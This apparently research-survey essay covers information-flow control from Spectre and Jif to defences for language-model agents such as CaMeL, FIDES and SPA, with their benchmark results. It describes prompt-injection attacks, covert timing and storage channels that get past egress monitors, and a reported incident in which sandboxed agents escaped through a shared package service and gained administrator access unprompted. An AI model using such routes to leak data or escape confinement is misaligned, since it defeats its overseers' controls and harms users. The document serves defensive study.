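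If the interval starts at one second and doubles after each missed slot, at most 16 misses fit in a day. Each miss happens at one of at most 86,400 possible times, so the timing reveals no more than 16 × log₂ 86,400, or about 262 bits. Over ten days the limit rises only to about 375 bits. However, after ten misses the program can send only one message every 17 minutes. Schedules that lengthen the interval more slowly reduce this delay but allow more leakage.

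### Spectre

Spectre, the attack that led browsers to adopt site isolation, showed in 2018 that a system could enforce every label correctly and still leak. Consider a routine that checks a position before reading from a list:

```
if (i < length)
  y = table[list[i]]
```

To save time, a modern processor predicts the result of the check and starts running the next line before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor has read something beyond the end of the list, possibly a secret. It discards `y`, but the entry it fetched from `table` stays in the *cache*, a small, fast memory. Which entry it fetched depends on the secret, so an attacker who identifies the entry by timing later reads learns something about the secret.

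Neither a compiler nor a kernel detects this leak, because the program as written never reads past the end of the list and no process sends a forbidden message. Noninterference proofs specify what an outsider can observe, and most omit the cache and the clock. The seL4 proofs, for example, omit timing channels. Browser makers first responded by making their clocks less precise, the same approach as fuzzy time, but a script can recover a faint signal by averaging many measurements.

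### Signals in an agent's behaviour

Storage channels can link agents too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations ran in separate sandboxes but communicated through a shared service for downloading software packages, because programs in different sandboxes could write to it.

An agent that passes every check on the contents of its messages can still reveal a secret through whether it calls a tool, how often and when. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which one model writes a plan from the user's request and another processes untrusted data, as in the dual-LLM pattern. A custom interpreter tracks where data came from and checks each tool call against a policy. Suppose the plan is to request a public weather forecast only if a private email mentions a trip. The request contains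 nothing private, but whoever runs the weather service learns that the email mentioned a trip. Checking the contents of the request can't catch this implicit flow, so the interpreter would also have to label the decision to make the request, as a compiler does with its program-counter label.

Even when decisions are labelled, information can still leak through timing. Kravchenko and colleagues exclude covert timing channels from APPA's formal scope. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, a paper from a company that develops such a monitor, points out that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. The monitor therefore aims to limit the rate of leakage. It keeps a budget of suspicious bits for each destination and delays or blocks messages that exceed it. It can also add random delays, which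 only reduce a timing channel, or send at a constant rate, which closes it.

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested what a website can learn from an agent's choices. They assumed the attacker could get the agent to visit a page offering links on different topics. The agent chose a link based on what its user had asked. With four topics, this choice revealed the correct one in 93.8% of the trials in which the agent made a request, compared with 25% for guessing. Timing signals identified the correct topic 58.6% of the time.

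Liang and colleagues recovered most of the concepts in users' questions by following up each choice with narrower ones. Their average score was 0.89 on a scale where 1 means finding every concept and adding no wrong ones. Four existing defences, including the information-flow system Fides, changed the score by less than 0.03. The attack works because an agent looks for pages relevant to its task, so it reveals the user's interests much more readily than other information it has read, such as a password.

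Their own defence fetches a fixed number of pages without using any private information, then lets the agent choose among them on the user's side. This is a form of Lampson's masking. It cut the score to 0.39, so the attacker still gets some information.

### What encrypted replies reveal

A system can leak information even when no program in it is hostile. Services often send a model's reply over the internet piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides each piece's text but not its size or timing. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone watching the network could identify a conversation's topic from these. They collected replies from 28 models to 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above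 97% on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations without flagging others. The lowest score was 71.2%.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected how a classifier would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, a classifier set to find at least 5% to 20% of those conversations would raise no false alarms. But for several models, the share of correct alarms drops from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half the target conversations. One false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test questions would account for that drop, so the test was too small to establish an error rate below one in 10,000. The experiment also covered only one topic.

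The researchers tested three countermeasures on versions of GPT-4o mini, which proved hard to protect. Adding random text to each piece of a reply lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending *tokens*, the short units in which a model writes, in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, although grouping worked much better for most other models they tested. Inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random text to their streamed replies. Sending packets of a fixed size at a constant rate would hide more, but users would wait longer for each word.

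### When such a channel matters

An attacker has little reason to use a slow channel while a fast one is open. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that a malicious user with a high clearance doesn't need a covert channel to compromise secret data. The attacks on ChatGPT's Mac application and Claude Code put the secret in an address. In the OpenAI incident, the package service would also make internet requests for the agents, which let them get around the network restrictions. For most agents today, closing routes like these matters more than hiding the timing of tool calls.

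Once labels block the obvious routes, the size of the secret matters most. An agent that picks one of four links per task reveals at most two bits each time, so it would need at least 64 tasks to leak a 128-bit key and far more to leak a mailbox. But a single bit can reveal whether a company has agreed to a merger or whether a patient's test was positive. If such a secret is worth protecting from a supplier, a mail assistant could send the supplier one status message at six every evening, whatever the mailbox contains. Sending the message would then reveal nothing, but the supplier would have to wait until evening for an answer.

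## Why was information-flow control so little used?

Long before anyone built agents, researchers had shown that labels can block the obvious routes by which ordinary programs leak data, but hardly anyone outside research used the results. In an introduction to the analysis of secure information flow, Smith cites a survey with about 150 references but says that the approach has not been "employed much in practice". Researchers have blamed the extra work for programmers, the need to redesign applications, slow tracking, the difficulty of writing policies and a lack of buyers. Each explanation fits only some of the older systems.

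### An email client in Jif

Hicks, Ahmadizadeh and McDaniel (2006), in *From languages to systems*, describe JPmail, an email client written in Jif, the version of Java with labels in its types. They call it the first real-world application in such a language, because earlier ones were "toy" programs. Jif gave them the basic means to control individual flows, but they needed extra tools, services and language extensions to state and enforce the client's policies.

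Users of JPmail, an email client, write some of its policies themselves, in a file that lists the encryption methods each person trusts. JPmail may send a message only after encrypting it with a method the recipient trusts. It also has fixed rules, such as one that lets login details go only to the mail server.

In their 2007 work on SELinux, Hicks and colleagues wrote that programming in Jif "can be a frustrating endeavor", though they found it manageable for small utilities and some user applications. One difficulty is tracing errors, because the compiler reports the flow it can't accept, but the mistake may be a label elsewhere in the program. *Jifclipse* argues that simple error messages are often not enough to find and fix a leak, and presents a programming environment for Jif designed to help.

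Other researchers blame the design of the languages. The dissertation *Practical secure information flow in programming languages* argues that trying to support every modern language feature made the type systems complicated and restrictive, while error reporting and label inference got little attention. *Static Information Flow Control Made Simple* (2022) blames lattices and the need to reason separately about secrecy and integrity. It proposes a single framework for both and tries it on code that handles private encryption keys in a web framework and a messaging server.

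The SIF web applications needed heavy annotation, so the burden on programmers is real. But researchers wrote those applications, as well as JPmail and the Cocoon case studies, so they are weak evidence of how ordinary programmers would manage. Rust shows that programmers will sometimes accept a strict compiler. Its compiler rejects many programs that would run correctly, and newcomers often find its memory rules hard to learn. Companies adopted it anyway because it prevents a common class of memory errors without slowing programs down. Jif's benefit, preventing information leaks, is harder to notice because a leak usually doesn't make a program crash.

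### Getting labels from log files

*Transparent DIFC* (Liu, Kandikuppa and Bates, 2022) attributes the limited use of decentralized information-flow control (DIFC) mainly to the redesign it required. DIFC lets ordinary principals create labels and authorize releases, but it had always required someone to rewrite applications or add instructions for handling labels. If several programs shared a policy, their development teams had to coordinate the changes. Asbestos introduced event processes to keep different users' data apart within one server, but these added to the work because developers had to mark them in the source code.

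Liu and colleagues noticed that many applications already record whose request they are handling, in their logs. Their system, T-DIFC, uses these records to set labels. With the MoinMoin wiki, it would work roughly like this:

1. An administrator writes a pattern that matches the wiki's log message for a successful login and picks out the user's name.
2. Alice logs in, and the wiki writes its usual message to the log file.
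3. The kernel sees the write, matches the pattern and gives that process Alice's label.
4. The kernel passes the label on to files the process writes, and stops the process from reading other users' data.
5. When the log shows that the process has started work for Bob, the kernel switches to Bob's label.

The wiki itself doesn't have to change, but the administrator must also set up the web server so that each process serves only one person at a time.

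Liu and colleagues surveyed 15 popular open-source applications and found that T-DIFC worked on a variety of them. It caused no measurable slowdown in ProFTPD, a file server, under a realistic policy that separated users whose accounts existed only in ProFTPD's own database. Ordinary Unix permissions can't separate such users.

The drawback of this convenience is that the application's own messages now determine its label. T-DIFC therefore has to assume that no attacker has taken over the application, although an attacker may still trick it into misbehaving. Flume, by contrast, confined the wiki code even if that code was hostile. An update that reworded the login message would presumably also break T-DIFC's policy until the administrator corrected the pattern.

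Older systems give some reason to doubt that redesign was the main obstacle. Flume needed changes to only a small part of MoinMoin, and HiStar ran many existing programs almost unchanged, but neither came into general use. However, both needed changes beneath the applications, including a new kernel for HiStar, which shifted some of the work to operating system suppliers. Similarly, no website could use COWL until a browser maker adopted it.

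### Slow tracking and false alarms

Brant and colleagues say run-time tracking is rare because it is slow and inaccurate. Fixing both problems together is hard, because tracking more kinds of flow takes more time and memory.

The problem goes back to the 1970s, when Fenton designed the *Data Mark Machine*, an abstract computer that keeps a program-counter label as it runs and checks every assignment against it. This works if each storage location has a fixed label. Fenton found that a program could leak secrets if the labels changed during a run, much as Russo and Sabelfeld's programs would decades later. But with fixed labels, a compiler or programmer has to work out in advance which data could reach each location, and Brant and colleagues regard the machine's own checks as perhaps redundant after that analysis.

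Yet Sabelfeld (2017), in *Taint Tracking without Tracking Taints*, says people have successfully deployed taint tracking in a range of security applications. The two accounts are compatible if they concern different uses. Brant and colleagues focus mainly on protecting a program while people use it, when a large slowdown affects every user. A team looking for vulnerabilities can run a slow tool overnight. Sabelfeld says such a tool needs few false alarms, because somebody has to investigate each one.

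Jif's compiler does most of the checking before the program runs, so slowness can't explain why so few people used it. False alarms better explain why compile-time checks were little used on existing code, since most of the warnings in the study by King and colleagues were false. They seem to matter less for programs written with labels from the start, such as the SIF applications, where imprecise analysis caused only one downgrade. But most potential users probably want to check software they already have.

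### Who can write the policy?

Useful programs have to release some secrets, so someone has to specify which releases are allowed in a form that a compiler or kernel can check. Zdancewic, who helped develop robust declassification, points out that many programs also have policies that change over time.

This is difficult even for small programs. In *Paragon for Practical Programming with Information-Flow Control*, Broberg, van Delft and Sands tested their extension of Java on two applications that others had written in Jif. One lets people play poker over the internet without a trusted dealer. Each player encrypts cards with a secret key and reveals the key at the end so that the other player can check the deal. The key must therefore stay secret only until the game ends.

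Jif can record who owns the key, but it can't directly express the rule that the key may be released only after the game. Programmers have to arrange the code so that the release can't happen too early. Jif also uses the same `declassify` operation for every release, so its policies can't distinguish a card released because the program has encrypted it from one released because the program has signed it.

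Paragon states such conditions with *locks*, which a program opens and closes as it runs. The key's policy permits its release once the `EndGame` lock is open. Broberg and colleagues also rebuilt JPmail, in 2,600 lines, with rules of this form:

`(User u) server: Receiver(mail, u), AESEncrypted(mail), TrustsAES(u)`

This lets a message go to the mail server if the program has encrypted it with AES, a standard encryption method, and its recipient trusts AES. The Paragon version opens the `TrustsAES` locks when it reads the user's policy file. The Jif version, JPmail, generated part of its source code from that file, so changing the policy meant recompiling the client. Broberg and colleagues were promoting Paragon as a competitor to Jif, but the need to recompile follows from how JPmail was built.

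Paragon's more flexible policy language did not make flow control popular either. This is a weak test of whether flexibility helps adoption, because Paragon lacked support for concurrent programs and a proof that its type system was sound. Its designers said it needed much more work to compete with existing languages. Its policies were also limited, because a lock can express only a condition that somebody has already thought of.

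Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* describes removing military secrets from material before release as almost impossible to automate with access restrictions, even though governments already have detailed rules about who may read what. Those rules don't identify which sentences in a secret document are harmless.

The browser's same-origin policy shows that a flawed policy can succeed. It treats pages from two departments of one company as unrelated if their host names differ, and it lets a page send data almost anywhere. But browser makers chose one rule for everybody, so most website developers never had to write a policy, and a site that needs an exception can use CORS.

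### The market for high-assurance systems

The US Department of Defense was the obvious customer for labelled systems, and its Orange Book was partly an attempt to create a market for them. It created only a small market at the highest class, A1, which only a handful of products reached. In 1987 the government told its agencies to bring their shared computers up to class C2 within five years, but C2 requires ordinary access control and auditing and does not require secrecy labels. Suppliers could therefore meet the largest source of demand without flow control.

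Digital's VAX security kernel is the best-known cancelled project. Digital designed it for class A1 and spent most of the 1980s on it. The kernel divided one computer into virtual machines that could run at different security levels. Each ran VMS or Ultrix, Digital's normal operating systems, and existing applications. It was fast enough that its developers did much of their own work on it. Digital cancelled it in 1990, before it became a commercial product.

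Later accounts give several reasons for this, including too few expected buyers, export controls on highly rated systems, and network support that fell short of what customers had come to expect. These causes are hard to separate. Better networking might have attracted more buyers, but adding it to an A1 system would have meant more code to verify and more channels to analyse. Slowness and the need to redesign software don't explain this well, since performance was tolerable and customers could have kept their software.

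Buyers also had a legal reason for caution. According to Cryptosmith, some defence officials call multilevel devices "felony boxes", because a faulty one can automatically break the laws on sharing classified information. Defence agencies largely kept a separate network for each classification level and bought *guards*, which are trusted gateways that check what passes between networks. A guard still has to decide what to release, but it is much smaller than an operating system, and the agency can add a human reviewer. The market for guards survived, so the military did want flow control at the boundary between networks, if not throughout its computers.

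### SELinux and Windows

Weaker forms of flow control are very widely used. SELinux, which adds mandatory controls to Linux, is on by default in Red Hat's distributions, and Android has used it to confine the whole system since 2014. Most installations rely on *type enforcement*, a table of which kinds of process may use which kinds of file. The table doesn't have to be transitive, so it can allow secret data to reach the public only through a sanitiser, which a lattice can't express. But it gives no general guarantee about where data ends up. SELinux also offers levels like those in Bell-LaPadula, but few people use them.

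Even the rules on security levels have large exceptions. In 2007, Hicks and colleagues found that SELinux's strict multilevel policy gave special privileges to between 30 and 40 types of application, including the programs that change passwords and accept remote logins. Another was `logrotate`, which archives old log files. It reads logs at several levels, keeps a configuration file that anyone can read, runs scripts and can email logs to people. The operating system can't check whether `logrotate` mixes data from different levels, so the policy treats it as trusted.

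Hicks and colleagues proposed closing this gap with Jif. They rewrote `logrotate` so that the compiler could check that different programs' logs stayed separate and that no log data reached the configuration file. A service called SIESTA compared the program's labels with the SELinux policy before running it. This approach uses each technique where it works best, but someone has to rewrite each trusted program, and distributions kept the exemptions instead.

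Windows has labelled processes and files with integrity levels since Vista, released to the public in 2007. A process at the low level can't change files at the medium level, which includes most of a user's files. Internet Explorer used this to limit what a hostile web page could do if it took over the browser, and Chrome later used the same levels in its sandbox.

This is close to Biba's looser policy, which restricts writing upwards but not reading. By default, a low-integrity process can still read most files that the user can read, so integrity levels alone don't protect secrets. A medium-integrity word processor stays at medium after it opens a stranger's document. This avoids label creep, but the document can influence everything the word processor writes.

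### Taint analysis in code review

Companies also use flow analysis to review new code. GitHub's CodeQL and Meta's Pysa can follow data through a program's text from sources to sinks without running it. Take two Python functions:

```python
def show(text):
    page.write_html("<p>" + text + "</p>")

def greet(request):
    show(request.args["name"])
```

The analyser first determines that any argument to `show` reaches the dangerous function `write_html`, and stores this as a summary of `show`. When it gets to `greet`, it finds that a visitor controls the name passed to `show`, so it reports a possible cross-site scripting flaw. It doesn't need to examine `show` again for each caller, which helps it analyse very large programs.

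A small security team writes the lists of sources, sinks and sanitisers that taint-analysis tools use, so other programmers don't have to. The tools mostly track explicit flows, and the team can drop a rule that produces too many false alarms, so the tools find bugs but don't guarantee noninterference. Programmers see the findings as comments on code they are about to submit, when problems are easiest to fix.

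### Meta's Policy Zones

Policy Zones comes closer to the original idea. Meta described it publicly in 2024 as a way to enforce *purpose limitation*, which means using personal data only for the purposes it was collected for. For example, a company might collect a phone number to secure an account and forbid its use in advertising. Engineers label data and code, and Policy Zones checks flows as programs run, both in services that answer users' requests and in batch jobs that process stored data. A team can start by only logging violations, then fix the flows it finds and switch to blocking.

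Unlike Bob and Preparer in the tax example, Meta controls the programming languages, the databases and the data warehouse, so it can add labels to all of them and tell its engineers to use them. It also has a strong reason to do so, because European law requires purpose limitation, and its 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission cost it $5 billion and required a much stricter privacy programme. The main evidence that Policy Zones works is Meta's own description. The system protects users from mistakes inside Meta, but not from Meta itself.

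### Have capabilities done better?

Capabilities spread further than information-flow control, usually without being called capabilities. Every Unix-like system has file descriptors. Phones and sandboxed Mac applications also use the operating system's file pickers. When the user selects a photo, the system gives the application access to that photo only. The user's choice identifies the file and grants permission in one step, as happens when the shell opens files for `cat`.

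Some newer platforms are built on capabilities. In Fuchsia, an operating system that Google began shipping on Nest Hub displays in 2021, programs use kernel resources through *handles*, which are capabilities. Programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format, can use a system interface called WASI. A WASI program starts without access to any files, and whoever runs it can give it access to particular directories.

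These are still partial successes. Most desktop programs run with all their user's authority, and Fuchsia runs on very few of the world's computers.

The security researcher Peter Gutmann was unimpressed by the general case for capabilities. In a 2015 message to a cryptography mailing list, he compared *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller and colleagues, to an imaginary "Monorail Myths Demolished". He argued that anyone can refute objections by picking examples carefully and proposing solutions that don't have to work in practice. He recalled a paper claiming that X.509, the standard for digital certificates, could work if everybody used smart cards for everything. The claim was valid, but there was no way to get everybody to do that.

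Gutmann is right that a proof that capabilities can enforce confinement is little evidence that anyone will deploy them. His message doesn't show that capability systems fail, though, because he offers no evidence about how they performed. KeyKOS factories confined untrusted programs very well, but most people have never used one. People use file pickers every day, despite their much weaker guarantee, because they have to choose files anyway.

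### What would settle the question?

In most of the successful cases, a platform owner or a small specialist team did the labelling or granted the access, and everyone else worked much as before. Content Security Policy fits this pattern, since it worked badly while each website had to write its own list of trusted servers. The designers of the successful systems also allowed exceptions and gave up noninterference where it got in the way. For example, SELinux trusts `logrotate`, Windows ignores most reads, and code-review tools miss many implicit flows.

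This favours the explanations based on programmer burden and policy, but the cases don't test them separately. When Microsoft chose integrity levels for Windows, it spared programmers both from adding labels and from deciding what the labels should be. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving ordinary programmers the same task with and without labels, and then varying who writes the policy. T-DIFC offers a test of the redesign explanation because it removes most of the redesign work. If administrators still don't want it, the obstacle is probably something else.

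The market explanation is the hardest to test. We can't tell from one cancelled kernel what buyers would have done with a better product. Meta built Policy Zones when misusing data had become expensive, which suggests that demand matters a great deal. But Meta also had the control and the engineers to build it, so a smaller company facing the same penalties would be a better comparison.

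## Which classical assumptions fail for language-model agents?

SELinux and Policy Zones control programs whose code somebody can read. In an agent, a language model chooses each action, and nobody can work out its choices in advance by reading code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore argues that builders should treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown process, and enforce security outside the model.

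In this arrangement, a reference monitor checks every file access, command and network request against an explicit policy. Text that the agent reads cannot loosen that policy. The monitor assumes nothing about the model, so a forbidden action should fail whether it results from an injected instruction, a mistake or a model with the wrong goals. The monitor must also withstand attacks by the model, just as a kernel must cope with any system call from a hostile program. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and classifies each as a failure to control information flow, along with at least one other failure.

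### Five assumptions about ordinary programs

Computers normally keep code separate from data. A processor can mark memory as writable or executable but not both, which makes it much harder to run text from the network as a program. This assumption fails for a language model, which receives instructions and data in one stream. Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model to ignore instructions between them, but persistent attackers have repeatedly got past such training. Perfect separation would also prevent useful behaviour, such as reading a web page to learn how to use a service. Browsers face a similar problem with scripts from other sites, but a browser can identify the address each script came from and run it in a restricted frame. An agent often can't identify where an instruction came from, and has no reliable way to follow it with reduced permissions.

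Classical information-flow control assumes that labels spread by known rules. This holds for a language model only if its output takes the labels of its whole input, a crude rule that causes label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to refine the rule, none of which yet provides a general guarantee: estimating how much information each source contributed, changing an input and measuring the effect on the agent's actions, or tracking labels through the model's internal computation.

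Security policies are usually written for a fixed program. An Android developer knows what an app is for and can list its permissions before anyone installs it. An agent gets its task from the user in ordinary language, and the task can change during the conversation, so the program is not fixed unless the system commits to a plan first. A model could translate the request into formal rules, but a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" needs a definition of *sensitive*, which depends on the situation. A correct translation would allow and forbid the same actions as the original text in every state the agent could reach. No automatic check can establish this with certainty, because the original text is ambiguous.

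The assumption that actions come from a known vocabulary holds for some agents but not others. A mail assistant with six tools has a short list of possible actions, like an operating system's list of system calls. An agent with a command line or a browser can combine programs and addresses in ways nobody has listed. For example, Claude Code's approval rules missed `ping`.

Designers can keep the monitor deterministic, because it doesn't need to contain a language model. Some products instead use a second model to judge the first one's actions. The second model may catch problems that no rule describes, but an attacker can write text that misleads both models. If a model writes the policy and an ordinary program enforces it, the enforcement is deterministic but the rules may be wrong.

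Some critics doubt that any monitor can contain a capable model, because the model will find flaws in it. The OpenAI incident involving a shared package service supports this worry. The agents also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, without any outside attacker directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that this was a familiar kind of confinement failure, in which the shared service left routes out of the sandboxes.

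This reply explains the incident but doesn't show that builders will find every such route next time. The paper's stronger argument for explicit policies is that people can read them, check them against a specification and tighten them without reopening anything they already block, whereas training a model offers no such assurance.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan first

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, restores the assumption of a fixed program. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed for assistants with access to private data. One model sees the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. If the user asks for a summary of the latest message from Acme, a supplier, to go to the accounts department, the plan might look like this:

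```python
mail = get_last_email(sender="billing@acme.example")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this message", mail)
send_email(to="accounts@ourfirm.example", body=summary)
```

The planning model never receives Acme's message, so an instruction hidden in it can spoil the summary but can't add a step or change the address.

An interpreter runs the plan, tags each value with its sources and the principals who may receive it, and checks the tags against a separate policy for each tool. For example, the mail tool's policy might require every recipient to be a permitted reader. If Acme wrote only to the user, the accounts department may not be one. As TechSpot explains, the interpreter can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it. A payment tool could require account numbers to come from the user's own supplier records, which would stop the fraudulent invoice. These policies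 can be more specific than a comparison of labels in a lattice, but Girrens and Wang point out that the security guarantee then depends on the developer getting each policy right.

The CaMeL paper calls its tags "capabilities", but unlike a capability in KeyKOS or seL4, a CaMeL tag doesn't grant access to anything. It only restricts what the plan may do with a value, so it is closer to a label with a reader list, as in Myers and Liskov's model.

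*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's choice of Python. Even the restricted version lets variables change type, lets programs inspect their own structure and uses exceptions to control what runs next. These features make it hard to prove, before a plan runs, where its data will go. Exceptions also caused most of the false alarms when King and colleagues tested Java code. The paper recommends a small purpose-built language with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

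### FIDES: hiding what the planner doesn't need

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner choose each step after seeing earlier results. FIDES keeps a label on the planner's context. If a tool returns something with a more restrictive label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner might see a message's date, for example, but only `#read_emails_0.body` in place of the text. It can then do one of the following:

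- Pass the variable to a tool without reading it.
- Have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The answer goes into another variable.
- Open the variable, which adds its label to the context and limits what the agent can do afterwards.

An ordinary program checks the labels before each tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, requires a trusted context. A tool that sends data can also require that every recipient be allowed to read that data. If the planner opens Acme's message, it can no longer make a payment in that context without an exception.

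The planner can also ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. The label records this format, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted message but refuse free text, which could contain injected instructions.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy* rather than the stronger property of noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers the data that moves through a given sequence of tool calls, but not what an observer learns from the choice of sequence. They argue that noninterference would essentially forbid any call with public effects after any call that might read a secret.

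*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that CaMeL and FIDES also trust the planning model. Neither design therefore treats the model as an untrusted process, and a planner that misunderstands the user can pay the wrong person even when everything in its context is trusted.

The mail assistant would handle four requests as follows:

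| Request | With CaMeL | With FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the latest three messages to a colleague | The plan passes them on unread | The planner passes on a variable unread |
| Summarise them for a colleague | The quarantined model writes the summary | The quarantined model writes the summary |
| Add a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting | The plan includes the condition from the start | The planner opens a yes-or-no answer and then decides |
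| Do whatever Acme's message asks | The planner can't write the steps, because it can't see the message | The planner can read the message, but can't then take consequential actions without an exception |

An attacker can still affect the successful tasks. For example, one of the messages could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the summary itself to be trusted, but then the assistant could not send a summary of a stranger's message.

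### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. The basic agent puts every result directly into the model's context.

| AgentDojo tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
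| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, FIDES did better than the basic agent except on travel tasks, where the policy allowed many tools even in an untrusted context. But it completed far fewer tasks than the basic agent without checks. A better model narrowed the gap, and with o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent when neither used checks.

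Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES, but none succeeded against either once checks were on. These counts come from the team's own review of AgentDojo's scores, which had recorded three successes against FIDES with checks on. The team excluded some attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or revealing a secret. A user who received a false summary might still consider the attack successful.

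Hiding the data has other drawbacks. Each question to the quarantined model adds a step, which takes time and uses more tokens. Costa and colleagues had not optimised this. Kolluri and colleagues report a loss of up to 30% in completed tasks on AgentDojo for systems such as FIDES and CaMeL.

### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to flow control. The score for a protected agent includes only tasks that it completes without human help. The unprotected agent's score ignores the approvals that real products request before consequential actions. They therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals:

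TCR@*k* = (completed tasks with no more than *k* policy violations) / (all tasks)

Each violation counts as one request for approval. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes alone. Kolluri and colleagues also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With the o3-mini model, the results on AgentDojo were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals across all completed tasks |
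|---|---|---|
| Basic, asking before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic, asking only when a flow check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

The reduction in approvals was larger with o4-mini. PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a message instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a trustworthy email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the user endorses a malicious one by mistake, the attacker gets all ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out the equivalent for secrets, because whether to release private data depends too much on the recipient and purpose.

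On WASP, a test of browser agents, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack and needed no approvals, while attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. This was an easy test for PRUDENTIA because WASP's only ordinary tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which requires reading untrusted text.

The approval counts are based on the assumption that users respond correctly. In a user study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 39 of 120 when they also saw a chronological log, and 29 of 120 with the study's own display of the same facts. The difference between the last two results could be due to chance. More information clearly helped, but participants still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best display. Requesting fewer approvals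 therefore helps only if users make better decisions about the remaining requests, or if the flow checks stop enough dangerous requests before they reach users.

### Remembering a message until tomorrow

An attack has more time to work when an agent keeps a memory. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks on Monday for the details of an Acme invoice and on Tuesday tells the agent to pay it. If the agent saved the attacker's account number without a label, nothing would mark it as untrusted when the planner runs on Tuesday.

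The SPA system plans each request once, before it runs any tools. It stores each result as a value, a label and a description. Later planners see only the description, such as "payment details from an Acme invoice". The value returns only when a plan retrieves it, and it keeps its original label, so the payment tool would still refuse the account number on Tuesday.

SPA uses a small planning language with six kinds of step, much as *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends. This lets it check the whole plan before running it, including implicit flows through conditions and loops. If the check fails, SPA rejects the request without letting the planner try again, because the planner could otherwise revise an unsafe plan little by little until it passed.

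Girrens and Wang tested memory by splitting AgentDojo's tasks into several requests. With no attack present, the flow checks cut the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%. When an earlier request had stored the necessary result, later plans retrieved it 89.9% of the time, so most of the loss came from rejected plans rather than failed retrieval.

The test provides less evidence about delayed attacks. With the flow checks off, attacks succeeded in only 0.3% of runs, compared with 0.2% with the checks on. Showing stored values directly to later planners raised the 0.3% rate to just 0.6%. Girrens and Wang say the attack they used tests poisoned memory only weakly, so SPA's near-perfect score is mostly evidence that it stops ordinary injections.

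### When the message has to decide

None of these designs deals well with a request to do whatever a message asks. Such tasks are common in some jobs. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depended on untrusted data in 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks, but only 5% of its office tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES by design blocks payments after the agent reads the file.

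Limiting a message's influence to a choice from a fixed list helps if someone can foresee the options. For example, the message might determine whether the agent schedules a meeting, forwards an email or sends an out-of-office reply. The list limits the damage from a wrong choice, but the sender still makes the choice, and several choices in a row can give them considerable control. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results don't show how well it works.

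Otherwise, someone has to decide whether to follow this message. A digital signature can show that instructions for a service came from the service's owner, but not that they are safe. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests giving the agent limited access to explore, then asking the user for any extra access its plan needs. The user would then have a specific plan to judge. But a malicious message could still shape that plan, and the user may know no more about Acme's request than the agent does.

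### Could better-trained models make this unnecessary?

People who favour training over flow control can point to the costs above. A basic agent completed almost all the banking tasks, while FIDES with checks completed about half. If training made successful attacks rare enough, many users would reasonably prefer the agent that did its job. SPA's own results give this argument some support. On the ordinary AgentDojo tasks, its flow checks eliminated four successful attacks out of 949 attempts but nearly halved the task score. (Even without those checks, SPA hid tool results from its planner, so this doesn't show that training alone would do as well.)

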